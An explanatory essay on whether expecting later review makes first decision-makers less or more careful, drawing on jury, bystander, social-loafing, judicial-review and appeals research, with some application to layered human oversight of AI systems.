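# How the Prospect of Later Review Affects the Care of the First Decision-Maker

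## The question and why it matters

Many institutions let one person make a decision and give someone else the power to correct it. An appeal court can change what a trial court did, a second nurse recalculates a drug dose, and an auditor reopens a tax file. The reasoning is that two chances to catch a mistake are better than one. This assumes that the prospect of review doesn't change how the first person works, but that person usually knows a review may follow. Researchers in law, psychology and economics have asked whether knowing this makes people more or less careful, and the question now also arises for people who supervise AI systems.

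A Mississippi jury had convicted Bobby Caldwell of killing the owner of a small grocery store during a robbery and had to choose between death and life in prison. His lawyers asked for mercy and told the jurors that his life was in their hands. The prosecutor called this unfair and told them, "Your job is reviewable." The trial judge agreed that the jurors should know that a higher court would automatically review a death sentence. The jury sentenced Caldwell to death, but the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the sentence in *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985). The justices could not rule out that the prosecutor's remark had affected the jurors, though they did not claim to know what effect it had.

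The jury in that case was the first decision-maker, meaning the person or group whose decision takes effect unless someone later changes it. Later review means any second look at that decision by another body with the power to correct it.

The prospect of later review could make the first decision-maker either less careful or more careful. Suppose a juror is still undecided when the prosecutor finishes. She might stop struggling with the decision and go along with the majority because she expects judges to fix any mistake. Or she might go back over the evidence because the state's highest court will soon examine what her jury did and could expose its errors. A third possibility is that neither reaction is the natural one, and that the effect depends on how likely review is, what it can change, and whether the person who made the mistake faces any consequences.

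The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has long studied accountability, holds something close to this third view. He told Government Executive (2017) that having to answer to others nearly always changes how people decide, but that only carefully designed forms of accountability make them more self-critical, and most forms do not improve judgment. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested a model that predicts that people who know the views of those they must answer to, and have not yet committed themselves, will take the low-effort route of adopting a position those people will accept. A juror who thought she knew what the higher court wanted might then think less because of the review, while still caring a good deal about how it turned out.

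Designers who add later checks to a decision need to know whether those checks make the first decision-maker more or less careful, and layered checks are now common in AI oversight. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), every legal regime for AI relies on human oversight as a safeguard. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework that divides this oversight into layers. In its recruitment example, a person in the real-time layer can ignore the software's evaluation and assess an applicant independently, while people in two further layers, for systemic and compliance oversight, can stop the software altogether. Counting only the errors that the further layers catch would overstate their value if their presence makes the person in the real-time layer careless, and understate it if their presence makes that person careful.

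### Responsibility, care and accuracy

Felt responsibility is how far a person regards the outcome as their own doing. Care is the effort they put into getting the decision right, which shows in the time they spend, the information they examine and the errors they catch. Final accuracy is how good the decision is once everyone, including reviewers, has finished with it. Whether jurors who feel less responsible deliberate less is an empirical question, and so is whether juries that deliberate less get more sentences wrong.

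In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The images were blurred except where the student moved a small window over them with the mouse, so the program could log how much of each board the student uncovered and for how long. Half the students worked alone. The other half believed they were double-checking boards that a robot arm had already inspected, and its marks appeared on their images. The marks were correct and complete for the first three quarters of the session, and then the robot missed five defects.

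Both groups said they felt responsible for the task. They uncovered about the same area and took about the same time. Yet the students who worked after the robot found on average 3.30 of the five missed defects, against 4.23 for those who worked alone. Anyone who had only asked the students how they felt, or only timed them, would have concluded that the robot made no difference. The experimenters suspect that the students who followed the robot kept moving the mouse but stopped taking in what it uncovered. If so, even time spent is an imperfect measure of care.

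Final accuracy went the other way. The robot had marked 91 of the 96 defects. Add the students' 3.30 and the pair caught about 94, provided that the students left the correct marks alone. People working alone caught roughly 80%. The human half of the pair was less attentive and the boards still came out better. (The robot's reliability was scripted, so the size of that gain reflects the experimenters' choice. The possibility of such a gain does not.)

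A system's design can also improve outcomes while reducing human responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) considers people who oversee autonomous delivery drones with software that restricts what the overseers may do. These restrictions can prevent crashes, but they also weaken the link between the overseer's actions and the result, and that link is the reason for having a responsible human there.

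More care does not guarantee more accuracy either, because people can attend closely to the wrong cues. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) note that people who expect to justify how they reached a judgment may attend to the problem more closely and use information more consistently, but suspect that this helps only in some situations.

All this limits what any one study can establish. A survey of jurors is evidence about how responsible they feel, and a log of how long someone looked at a file is evidence about care. Measuring accuracy requires knowing which final decisions were wrong, which is often impossible in sentencing. Engineers can measure it more easily because they can plant errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, recommends tracking both the time reviewers spend on each request and the share of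 planted errors they detect. A signature in a log is much weaker evidence than either measure. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that, under organisational pressure, a recorded human review may show very little about whether the organisation could have stopped anything harmful.

A first check can be careless for reasons unrelated to later review. People who sign off on AI output tend to approve it as a formality when they have too much to review or when the output reads fluently, according to the literature that *LAAF* (2026) surveys. To show that expecting later review makes the first check less careful, a study has to compare people who expect it with similar people, doing the same task, who do not.

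### How reviews differ

The word "review" covers arrangements that have little in common. One difference is what triggers the review. Automatic review covers every decision of a certain type. Sampled review covers only some, as when an auditor pulls one file in twenty. Other reviews happen only on appeal, so an error reaches the reviewer only if somebody notices it, objects to it and has the means to appeal.

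Reviewers also differ in how much weight they give to the first decision. In a fresh review (lawyers say "de novo"), they decide the matter as if nobody had decided it before. In a deferential review, they uphold the first decision unless it is clearly wrong. Fresh review might make the first decision-maker less careful than deferential review would, because the first decision counts for less, or more careful, because careless work is more likely to be discovered.

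Some reviews can also correct errors in both directions, while others cover only decisions that went one way. For example, an applicant who is wrongly denied a benefit can appeal, but one who wrongly receives it has no reason to.

Mississippi's review of Caldwell's sentence was automatic, deferential and one-way. The state's supreme court presumed that a jury's death sentence was correct, and a life sentence could not become a death sentence on appeal. One-way review makes jurors' behaviour hard to predict because it could tilt them towards either sentence, apart from any effect on their effort. Jurors who want to pass responsibility to someone else can do so only by voting for death, since a choice of life would not be reviewed. Jurors with reversal aversion, a wish not to be overruled that is separate from any wish to be right, can protect themselves by voting for life.

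The jurors in that courtroom heard that their decision could be reviewed, but not how deferential the review would be. This matters in many settings because people adjust their care to the review they imagine, while the number of errors corrected depends on the review that takes place. The worst combination is a first decision-maker who expects a thorough review and a reviewer who assumes the first decision was thorough.

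### Who checks first

Psychologists who study double checks distinguish people who work side by side from people who work in sequence. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, uses an aircraft crew as an example of checking side by side, since two people watch the same autopilot at the same time. Checking is sequential when one baggage screener flags a suspicious bag and another examines it, or when two radiologists read a mammogram one after the other. A sequential check is nonblinded if the second person sees what the first one found, and blinded otherwise.

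Much of the worry about double checks comes from research on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard on a task when sharing it than when doing it alone. In much of that research, people checked side by side. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job of monitoring an automated system found 25% fewer failures than people who did it alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. The loss disappeared when each person expected individual feedback. But neither person in such a pair decides first, and each can rely on what the other is doing at that moment.

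When two people work in sequence, the second can rely on work that is already done and perhaps visible. The first can rely only on the expectation of a later check, and may also expect the second person to notice any mistake. Cymek's 2024 experiment with simulated mammograms measured the two positions separately. When the first inspector's marks were passed to the second, first inspectors spent an average of 8.89 seconds per image, second inspectors 7.02, and people working alone 7.62. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, and the second inspectors saw scripted marks from a very reliable partner. Still, averaging the two positions would have hidden that difference, and a finding about second checkers, such as the one with the circuit boards, cannot be assumed to apply to the person who goes first.

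A person who supervises an AI system is often both a second checker and a first decision-maker. Suppose the system sends an approval prompt, a request that a person allow a proposed action before the system carries it out. The person is checking the machine's proposal, and so is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The person is also making the first decision if monitoring or an audit follows. A careless approval could result from automation bias or from the expectation of later review, and the two call for different remedies.

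### What a second check is worth

Some arithmetic shows how much slack a system can tolerate. Suppose a single check catches 90% of errors, so 10 out of every 100 survive. If we add a second check that catches 90% of the errors that reach it, and the first check is unchanged, 1 in 100 survives.

This calculation makes double checks attractive. Cymek gives a version with weaker inspectors, in which one person catches 70% of faults, two catch 91%, and three catch 97.3%. The calculation assumes that the checkers are completely independent, but she points out that people who know about each other rarely are.

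Most later review catches a much smaller share of errors than the first check does. Suppose a review corrects only 20% of the errors that get past the first check. Even competent reviewers may correct so few. A flawless audit of one file in five would correct 20%, and so would an appeal process in which people appeal a quarter of the wrong decisions and reviewers correct four fifths of those. If the first check still catches 90% of errors, 8 in 100 now survive instead of 10. If the first check slips to 87.5%, 12.5 errors get past it and 10 survive the review (12.5 × 0.8 = 10), as many as when the first check caught 90% and there was no review. If it slips to 85%, 12 survive, so adding the review has made the outcome worse.

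More generally, let $m$ be the share of errors the first check misses when it works alone, $m'$ the share it misses when a review will follow, and $r$ the share of the remaining errors that the review corrects. The review reduces the number of surviving errors only if

$$m'(1 - r) < m.$$

For a first check that catches 90% on its own, the break-even points are as follows.

| Share of remaining errors the review corrects | Errors surviving per 100 if the first check holds at 90% | Catch rate at which the gain is gone |
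|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0% |
| 50% | 5 | 80% |
| 20% | 8 | 87.5% |
| 5% | 9.5 | about 89.5% |

How much a drop in first checkers' care matters depends on how good the later review is. If the review is strong, first checkers could stop checking altogether and the system would be no worse than it was with one check. If the review is weak, a drop in care too small for most experiments to detect is enough to cancel the benefit.

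The sum holds $r$ constant, but the extra errors that a tired or trusting first checker lets through may be the easy ones, which a reviewer is more likely to spot. Suppose the first check slips to 85%, and the review corrects 20% of the original 10 errors but 60% of the 5 extra ones. Then 8 + 2 = 10 errors survive, so the system breaks even where the simple formula shows a loss. The sum also ignores correct decisions that someone then changes to wrong ones. Extra checkers raise extra false alarms. When Cymek's inspectors could not see each other's marks, pairs averaged 3.00 false alarms over 320 images, against 1.60 for people working alone.

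## The view that later review weakens care

A weak review reduces errors only if the first check remains almost as careful as before, and there are good reasons to expect it to become less careful. For example, a junior doctor might read X-rays overnight in an emergency department, and a senior radiologist would read them again in the morning. Until then, the junior's reading determines who goes home and who gets a cast.

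If a clinician misses a fracture on an X-ray and the radiologist who reviews it later misses it too, they share responsibility for the mistake. People feel less responsible when others could also act, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The clinician might feel less responsible and still examine the X-ray just as closely.

Her effort may also seem dispensable. An extra minute on a film helps the patient only if it reveals a fracture that the radiologist would have missed. This gives her a reason to look less closely even if she feels fully responsible and cares only about patients. Let $p(t)$ be the chance that she misses a fracture after looking for $t$ minutes, $L$ the harm from a fracture that nobody catches, and $c$ the cost of a minute she could have spent on another patient. Working alone, she should stop when one more minute prevents only as much harm as it costs:

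$$-\frac{dp}{dt}\,L = c.$$

If the radiologist will catch a share $r$ of whatever she misses, each of her minutes prevents only $(1-r)$ times as much harm, so she should stop when

$$-\frac{dp}{dt}\,(1-r)\,L = c.$$

That point comes sooner. Suppose that in each extra minute she finds the same fraction $k$ of the fractures still unfound, so that $-dp/dt = kp$. Alone, she stops when the share she misses has fallen to $m = c/(kL)$. If the radiologist will review her reading, she stops at $m' = c/(k(1-r)L)$, which is $m/(1-r)$. The radiologist then corrects a share $r$ of those misses, leaving $m$ uncorrected. This means her catch rate falls exactly to the break-even point in the earlier table. The patients whose films she reads gain nothing from the second reading, and its only benefit is the time she saves on the first.

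The exact cancellation depends on the assumption about $k$. She probably finds the easy fractures first, so with each further minute she finds a smaller fraction of those left. In that case, her care falls less and the patients gain something from the review. The model also leaves out her pride and reputation. Still, it shows that a conscientious person could cancel much of a review's benefit by taking less care.

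Finally, a decision may seem less serious if someone can undo it. A patient wrongly sent home can come back for a cast, so the junior may worry less about a provisional reading than a final one. This effect doesn't require a second person. A doctor who planned to reread her own X-rays in the morning might still hurry at night, even though she would have nobody to share the blame with.

### The students who heard a seizure

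The classic evidence on shared responsibility comes from a staged emergency. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, including one of a young man who said he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes his voice cut out. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not find out what anyone else was doing. Some believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four more people were listening. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

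The main comparison covered 52 women.

| Bystanders, counting the student | Students tested | Reported before the voice cut out | Chance that at least one bystander would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 84% |

The last column applies the experimenters' formula. If each of $n$ bystanders has a probability $P$ of reporting, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-P)^n$. By the time the victim's voice cut out, the chance that at least one of five hesitant bystanders had reported was about the same as the chance that a bystander who thought she was alone had. The five were also slower, since forty-five seconds into the fit the victim had about an even chance of help from a lone bystander and no chance of help from a group of five.

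Darley and Latané concluded that the presence of others had reduced the students' sense of personal responsibility, but they don't report measuring it directly. The students who thought others were listening said that this had not affected what they did. Students' answers to a checklist of thoughts they might have had did not differ significantly between groups. Many of those who never left the room had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and the experimenters took them to be still undecided rather than indifferent. Shared responsibility would explain their delay, but so would the belief that somebody else had probably gone for help already, which would make their own effort seem unnecessary.

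A smaller variation is more relevant to later review, because reviewers usually know more than the people they review. If people tend to rely on others, they should rely most on an expert. In this variation, the other bystander said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five students who heard him reported the seizure before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of those paired with an ordinary student. Five people are too few to show that an expert's presence makes others more helpful, and fetching the experimenter took no medical skill. But the result doesn't support the idea that people slacken most when someone better qualified is present.

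Later research has confirmed that individuals help less when others are present, though the effect is modest. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous situation as a real emergency more quickly, which agitates them more and so makes them more likely to help. The pattern is less clear in research on sexual violence. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual Violence* covers 17 studies of the presence of other bystanders, and in some of them that presence encouraged people to step in.

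Evidence from real conflicts is more encouraging. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and the odds that someone would intervene rose by about 10% with each additional bystander.

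This qualifies the 1968 result without contradicting it, because Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone helped, whereas Darley and Latané mainly measured whether each individual did. In the film, an average of about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, so most did nothing, but the victims usually got help. Some of those who did nothing may have held back because they could see that somebody was dealing with it. As with the circuit boards, the joint result can improve even if one person takes less care.

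The footage, though, offers little reassurance about X-rays or case files. A fight is obvious to everyone nearby, and bystanders can see one another. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review that covers the camera studies, attributes successful calming partly to coordination among bystanders. A hairline fracture that nobody has noticed prompts no one to act, and the junior doctor is asleep when the radiologist comes in, so the two cannot coordinate.

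In the Spanish study *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, about 800 participants imagined being the only witness to a man's violence against his partner, and about 750 imagined being one of several. Those who imagined other witnesses rated the bystander's responsibility slightly lower, at 5.14 on average against 5.45. But their stated readiness to call the police was almost the same (5.91 against 6.01), and neither that difference nor the one in readiness to help the victim was statistically significant. People may overestimate their own courage when answering a hypothetical question.

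### Working less hard in a group

Research on social loafing measures degrees of effort, which is closer to reading a file less carefully than helping in an emergency, where people either help or don't. In the oldest experiment, Ringelmann had workers pull on a rope and found that eight people together pulled with only 49% of the total force they could produce alone. Some of that loss could be bad timing, since people who pull at different moments waste force even if everyone is trying.

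Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, separated poor coordination from reduced effort as causes of lower group output. They first asked groups of six male students to clap and cheer as loudly as possible. The groups produced only 40% of the sum of the sound pressure their members produced alone. In a second experiment, 36 students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting. On some trials, a student shouted alone but believed others were shouting with him, so nobody could drown him out or distract him. Students shouted at 82% of their solo level when they thought they had one partner, and at 74% when they thought they had five. About half of the group's total loss came from reduced effort.

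Latané and colleagues offered several explanations for loafing. People may expect others to slack and refuse to do more than their share. They may aim for "enough" noise, which is easier to reach with help. Or they may see less connection between their effort and reward, since nobody could tell whose voice was whose. If a group of $n$ people shares the credit equally, each person gets only $1/n$ of the credit their effort adds. This last explanation implies that loafing should stop once each person's output is visible.

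Steven Karau and Kipling Williams tested that prediction and many others in *Social Loafing* (1993), a meta-analysis of 78 studies. On average, people working collectively put in a little under half a standard deviation less effort than people working alone. Loafing shrank or disappeared when someone could evaluate each person's contribution. It also shrank when the task or the group mattered to people, when they expected their co-workers to perform badly, and when their own contribution did not duplicate someone else's. Karau and Williams explain these results by proposing that people work hard on a shared task to the extent that they expect their own effort to produce a result they value.

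Later review meets some of the conditions on their list but not others. A second reading of the same X-ray duplicates the first by design, and people expect an eminent reviewer to perform well. Both should lead the first reader to put in less effort. But review often makes the first reader's work visible, and in the studies visibility largely eliminated loafing.

### Legislatures that leave the constitution to the courts

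The same worry has a long history in constitutional law. In the United States, after a legislature passes a statute, a court may refuse to apply it because it conflicts with the constitution. James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* (1893) that courts should strike down a statute only when the conflict is so clear that no reasonable person could doubt it. He argued this partly because he thought legislators were growing used to the courts' distrust and leaving questions about constitutional limits to them and, worse, had begun to assume that whatever the courts would permit was acceptable.

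Thayer extended the argument to voters in his short biography *John Marshall* (1901). He wrote that frequent judicial review tends to weaken the people's political abilities and deaden their "sense of moral responsibility." When courts correct a legislature's mistakes, citizens lose the education that comes from debating the matter and correcting the mistakes themselves. He pointed to the Granger cases of the 1870s, in which the Supreme Court let states cap what railroads and grain warehouses charged. He thought the political argument that followed did the country more good than the laws did harm.

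Mark Tushnet, a constitutional scholar, gave the idea its modern form in *Policy Distortion and Democratic Debilitation* (1995). In his terms, "democratic debilitation" occurs when legislators and the public stop discussing constitutional principles because they expect courts to do it. "Policy distortion" occurs when legislators do think about the constitution but draft their statutes to fit the courts' doctrine, even where they would otherwise have chosen a better policy. In *Taking the Constitution Away from the Courts* (1999), he argues that the poor quality of constitutional debate in legislatures, which defenders of judicial review often cite, can't show how legislators would behave without review, because they already expect it. Tushnet went much further than Thayer and proposed abolishing judicial review.

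A 2006 vote in the U.S. Senate shows the behaviour both men had in mind. The Military Commissions Act stripped foreign detainees at Guantánamo Bay of the right to challenge their detention in court. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, considered this provision unconstitutional and tried to remove it. When he failed, he voted for the bill anyway and said that the courts would clean it up. The Supreme Court struck down the provision two years later, in *Boumediene v. Bush*. Specter had noticed the problem and explained it in public, so if the prospect of review affected him, it did so by making a bad vote seem less final. He may also have had political reasons to support the bill, whatever the courts were likely to do.

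The argument that judicial review makes legislators careless is open to doubt, because they have many other reasons to neglect the constitution, such as crowded calendars and voters who reward a popular bill whether or not it survives in court. Abolishing review would not remove those reasons. Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter either. The Dutch constitution forbids courts to test acts of parliament against it, but Dutch legislators also receive advice on bills from a Council of State, so a difference in the quality of debate between the Netherlands and a country with judicial review could have more than one cause.

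The most direct evidence against Thayer and Tushnet comes from *Constitutional Deliberation in Congress* (2004), in which the political scientist J. Mitchell Pickerill compared debates in Congress before and after the Supreme Court began to enforce the limits of federal power more strictly in the mid-1990s. Members seldom raised those limits on their own, but paid more attention to them once a bill was at real risk of being struck down. This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that stricter review makes legislators stop thinking about the constitution. It doesn't refute Tushnet's complaint about policy distortion, however, since members who study what the Court will accept may still not be asking what the constitution requires.

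Thayer's remedy also has a drawback, in that courts that strike down only the clearest violations correct a smaller share of the legislature's errors. Thayer accepted this because he expected legislators to make fewer errors in return. If legislators don't become more careful, deferential courts let more bad statutes stand.

### From acting together to deciding first

It is unclear how much of the laboratory evidence applies to someone who decides first and faces review later, because the bystanders and shouting students in those experiments act at the same time, as equals, and cannot overturn one another's decisions. Lawyers and psychologists have nevertheless applied the evidence to later review. Sherman, in *The Capital Jury Project*, relies partly on bystander research when he argues that appeals reduce jurors' sense of responsibility.

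Part of the 1968 result may depend on timing, because a student in the six-person group could suppose that someone had already gone for help. A first decision-maker, such as the junior doctor, can suppose only that someone will review her decision later, which is a weaker excuse when a mistake has consequences overnight. The excuse is stronger when the review comes sooner, and strongest when the decision takes no effect until the review is over.

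A bystander can also do nothing and leave no trace, but a first decision-maker has to produce something, often with her name on it, that a reviewer will then examine. Karau and Williams found that loafing largely disappears under conditions close to these. The comparison holds only if the review reveals who made the mistake and someone follows it up. If the radiologist quietly corrects the report and never tells the junior, the junior's effort is about as hidden as it would be in a group task.

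The effect could be stronger when the reviewer can overturn the decision. In the shouting experiments, each student's effort always added to the total. Under fresh review, careful work on the first decision may add nothing to the final outcome, so the first decision-maker should see even less reason to try hard than the students did. This reason for slackening is much weaker under deferential review.

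Reviewable decisions also differ from shouting because nearly all of them aim at accuracy. Latané and colleagues drew this distinction themselves, and chose shouting because it is a pure test of exertion. The closest evidence they cite is a 1977 experiment in which people evaluated poems and editorials. Those who did so in a group of anonymous evaluators reported less mental effort. This suggests that loafing extends to judgment, though the experiment relied on participants' own reports of how hard they had tried.

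None of these experiments tests whether people take less care because a decision can be undone. The students thought they were hearing a real seizure and had no reason to expect a second chance to respond, and a shout can't be corrected afterward. The argument that people take less care when a decision can be undone rests mainly on stories such as Specter's.

The idea that effort falls when it seems to make no difference carries over best to later review, because the same reasoning applies whether the other person acts now or later. But the 18% drop in volume among students who thought they had one partner can't be used to estimate how many more fractures a doctor would miss. Inspection experiments are closer to the question because one person works before another. In Cymek's simulated mammogram task, the first inspectors spent no less time on each image than people who worked alone.

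## The view that later review strengthens care

Those first inspectors may have kept looking partly because a partner was about to see their marks. Review can expose hidden mistakes, and whoever made them may suffer for it. Suppose the senior radiologist corrects the overnight readings and also sends the junior doctor a list of the fractures she missed, with a copy to the head of the department. She and the department head then learn about many of her misses within hours, whereas without the second reading she would never hear about most of them.

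The earlier model of her night shift left out pride and reputation, but they are easy to add. Let $D$ be what it costs her each time the radiologist catches a fracture she missed. With the harm $L$, his catch rate $r$ and the cost of a minute $c$ as before, she should now stop looking when

$$-\frac{dp}{dt}\,[(1-r)L + rD] = c.$$

When she worked alone, the bracket was $L$, so the review makes her look longer only if $D$ is greater than $L$. That means a mistake the radiologist catches must bother her more than one that leaves a patient with an untreated fracture. This would be odd in a conscientious doctor but is more plausible in someone with little stake in the outcome, such as an official working through the fortieth routine claim of the week. Review should therefore increase care most among people who have few other reasons to be careful.

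Patients can gain even if she looks less closely than she would alone. Suppose she would miss 10% of fractures alone, and the radiologist catches half of what she misses. If being caught doesn't bother her, she misses 20% and both readers miss 10%, as in the earlier model. If it bothers her 40% as much as an untreated fracture, she misses about 14% and both miss 7%. If it bothers her 1.6 times as much as an untreated fracture, she misses fewer than 8% and both miss fewer than 4%. (These figures again hold $k$ constant.) A little embarrassment is enough to make the review worthwhile, but she must strongly dislike being caught to be more careful than she would be alone.

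### Having to justify a judgment

Psychologists have studied a broader version of this pressure called accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. In *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, Tetlock and Kim (1987) showed participants real test-takers' answers to 16 items on a personality questionnaire, then asked them to predict the same test-takers' answers to other items. Some participants learned before seeing any answers that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned this only after seeing them, and others did not have to justify anything.

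Participants who knew beforehand that their judgments would be reviewed formed more complex impressions of the test-takers. Their predictions were more accurate, and their confidence was closer to how often they were right. Participants who learned of the review afterwards did not benefit comparably, probably because they had already formed their impressions and could only look for reasons to support them.

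Tetlock had found the same pattern a few years earlier with evidence from a murder trial. People who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, so the order of the evidence affected how guilty the defendant seemed. The order had no effect on people who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but it still affected those who found out afterward.

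In 1999, Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed such experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*. They concluded that accountability produces careful, self-critical thought only under fairly specific conditions. People must learn about it before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy. It should also judge how people reached the decision, not only how it turned out. A sound decision can turn out badly through luck, so people judged only by results have less to gain from reasoning well and more reason to defend a choice they have made.

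When these conditions fail, accountability may have no effect on bias or make it worse. In some experiments Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, people who had to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because ignoring a detail is hard to defend to someone who might ask about it.

Many forms of later review meet some of these conditions. A federal trial judge knows from the start that the loser can appeal, usually doesn't know which appeal judges will hear the case, and often has to explain the ruling in writing. A jury usually gives no reasons, so an appeal court can't examine how the jurors reached their verdict. The junior doctor may know the radiologist well enough to guess what he would say about a doubtful film, and could then write that down instead of looking harder.

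Accountability has changed how people think more reliably than it has improved their accuracy. In *The role of complex thought in clinical prediction*, Ruscio tested 112 people on the kind of prediction clinicians make about patients. Accountability made their confidence more realistic under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues found that people were less confident when they had to justify how they reached a judgment, but their accuracy and strategy did not change.

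One possible explanation is that extra effort helps only when there is more to find. In a prediction task, people may have all the information in front of them and already be combining it as well as they can. With an X-ray or a long case file, a careless reader can miss something that a careful one would see. This is a reason to expect accountability to help more in inspection and case work than these two results suggest, though neither experiment tested this.

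### Appeals that never happen

The economist Steven Shavell has made the most precise case that the prospect of review improves first decisions. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) justified appeals as a way to correct mistakes after they are made. Litigants often know when a court has decided their case wrongly, so letting them appeal directs the higher court to the cases that need correcting. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) argued that appeals can also improve decisions that nobody appeals.

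Suppose a builder sues a customer and the correct award is $100,000. The judge sympathises with the customer and would like to award $60,000. An appeal would cost each side $10,000, and everybody knows that the appeal court would award the correct sum. If the judge awards $60,000, the builder will appeal, because he would spend $10,000 to gain $40,000. If she awards $90,000, an appeal would gain him only the $10,000 it cost, so he has no reason to bring one. She prefers $90,000 to the $100,000 that would follow an appeal, so she awards $90,000. The threat of an appeal raises the award by $30,000, even though nobody appeals.

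If $S$ is the correct award and an appeal costs each side $a$, nobody appeals an award between $S-a$ and $S+a$. The judge chooses whichever award in that range she likes best. Cheaper appeals narrow the range, and if the state paid the whole cost, she would have to award exactly $S$.

A low rate of appeals is therefore poor evidence of whether the right to appeal does any good, because appeals would be rare both if the threat of them worked perfectly and if nobody could afford one.

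Shavell compares appeals with random audits. Suppose that auditors check one decision in ten and, if it is wrong, correct it and penalise the judge. A judge who wants a wrong decision to stand will succeed nine times out of ten, so the penalty must exceed nine times her gain from that decision to deter her. Audits also cost money even if every judge behaves perfectly. Appeals are cheaper because they rely on people who already know what the judge did and have a reason to complain.

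The judge in this example gives way because an appeal would leave her with an award she likes even less, whether or not she minds being reversed. How much she minds starts to matter when she can't tell who will appeal. Some builders will accept $80,000 because they find litigation exhausting, and others will fight over the last $5,000. She then has a reason to gamble on a lower award, and some builders appeal. In this version of the model, her award falls between the one she wants and the correct one, and it moves closer to the correct one the more she minds being reversed.

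The threat of review works less well when only one side can appeal. In Shavell's example of Social Security claims, review restrains officials who are too strict but not those who are too generous. The threat also fails if the appeal judges share the trial judge's leanings, since they would uphold the award she wanted.

This argument is about obedience more than care. The judge already knows the correct award and merely prefers another, so she doesn't have to study the file harder. The argument can also apply to effort, because a judge who hasn't read the file can't tell which awards will provoke an appeal. Feess and Sarel say economists commonly assume that judges who worry about their reputation work harder to avoid reversal. The two also discuss a model in which judges who want the right outcome make less effort because the appeal court will correct them.

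The economic and psychological arguments differ on what the first decision-maker should know about the reviewer. Shavell's judge behaves best when she can predict the appeal court exactly, but people in the accountability experiments think hardest when they can't predict what their audience wants. The two arguments address different problems. A judge who knows the right answer but is tempted to depart from it needs to know that the appeal court will stop her. If she doesn't know the right answer, she needs a reason to look for it, and she might not look if she already knows what the appeal court wants.

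### How much judges dislike reversal

Review can make judges work harder only if they care about being reversed. US federal judges could easily not care, because they have life tenure and keep their jobs when they are reversed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Reversing rulings*, a trial judge describes receiving his state supreme court's opinion on a case he had decided 15 months earlier. He turned straight to the last page to see whether he had won. He also mentions colleagues who claimed not to care, including one who, when congratulated on being upheld, said he still thought he was right.

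Epstein, Landes and Posner (2013) offer more systematic evidence in *The Behavior of Federal Judges*. They tested what they call the paradox of discretion. If appeal courts defer to trial judges on matters such as sentencing, trial judges should feel free to follow their own politics there. The data gave this prediction only limited support, which they explain by reversal aversion: because many appeal judges defer less than they are supposed to, trial judges can't count on deference and avoid rulings that might be overturned. However, they infer this from how little politics showed up in the decisions, and trial judges who simply tried to follow the law would produce much the same pattern.

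Chen and Frankenreiter's *Judicial Compliance in District Courts* provides some support for that simpler explanation. It uses the random assignment of federal judges to estimate how a higher court's ruling affects similar cases already pending in lower courts. Lower courts became 29 to 37 percentage points more likely to rule the same way, but reversals had no significant effect. Chen and Frankenreiter take this as evidence that judges want to follow the law, which means they can respond to higher courts without fearing them.

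The hope of promotion may affect judges more than the embarrassment of being reversed. Epstein and colleagues compared judges who had a realistic chance of promotion with those who did not, and found that the first group tended to change how they decided cases. The effect was weaker among trial judges than among appeal judges hoping for the Supreme Court. If presidents and senators consider reversals when they fill higher posts, a reversal could hurt an ambitious trial judge's chance of promotion even though her current job is safe.

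None of this measures how carefully judges work. *What Do Federal District Judges Want?* (Choi, Gulati and Posner, 2012) comes closer, using data on federal trial judges from 2001 and 2002. In regions where the appeal judges had similar politics to one another, a trial judge could predict what they would uphold, but where they were politically mixed, the outcome of an appeal depended more on who heard it. Trial judges facing a mixed court published fewer but higher-quality opinions. Choi and colleagues conclude that these judges were trying to avoid reversal when they couldn't predict who would review their work.

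This fits the laboratory finding that people think harder when they don't know their audience's views, but it doesn't show that the judges put in more effort overall. A judge who publishes only her best opinions raises the average quality of her published work without improving any of it, and that average doesn't reflect the cases she disposed of without publishing.

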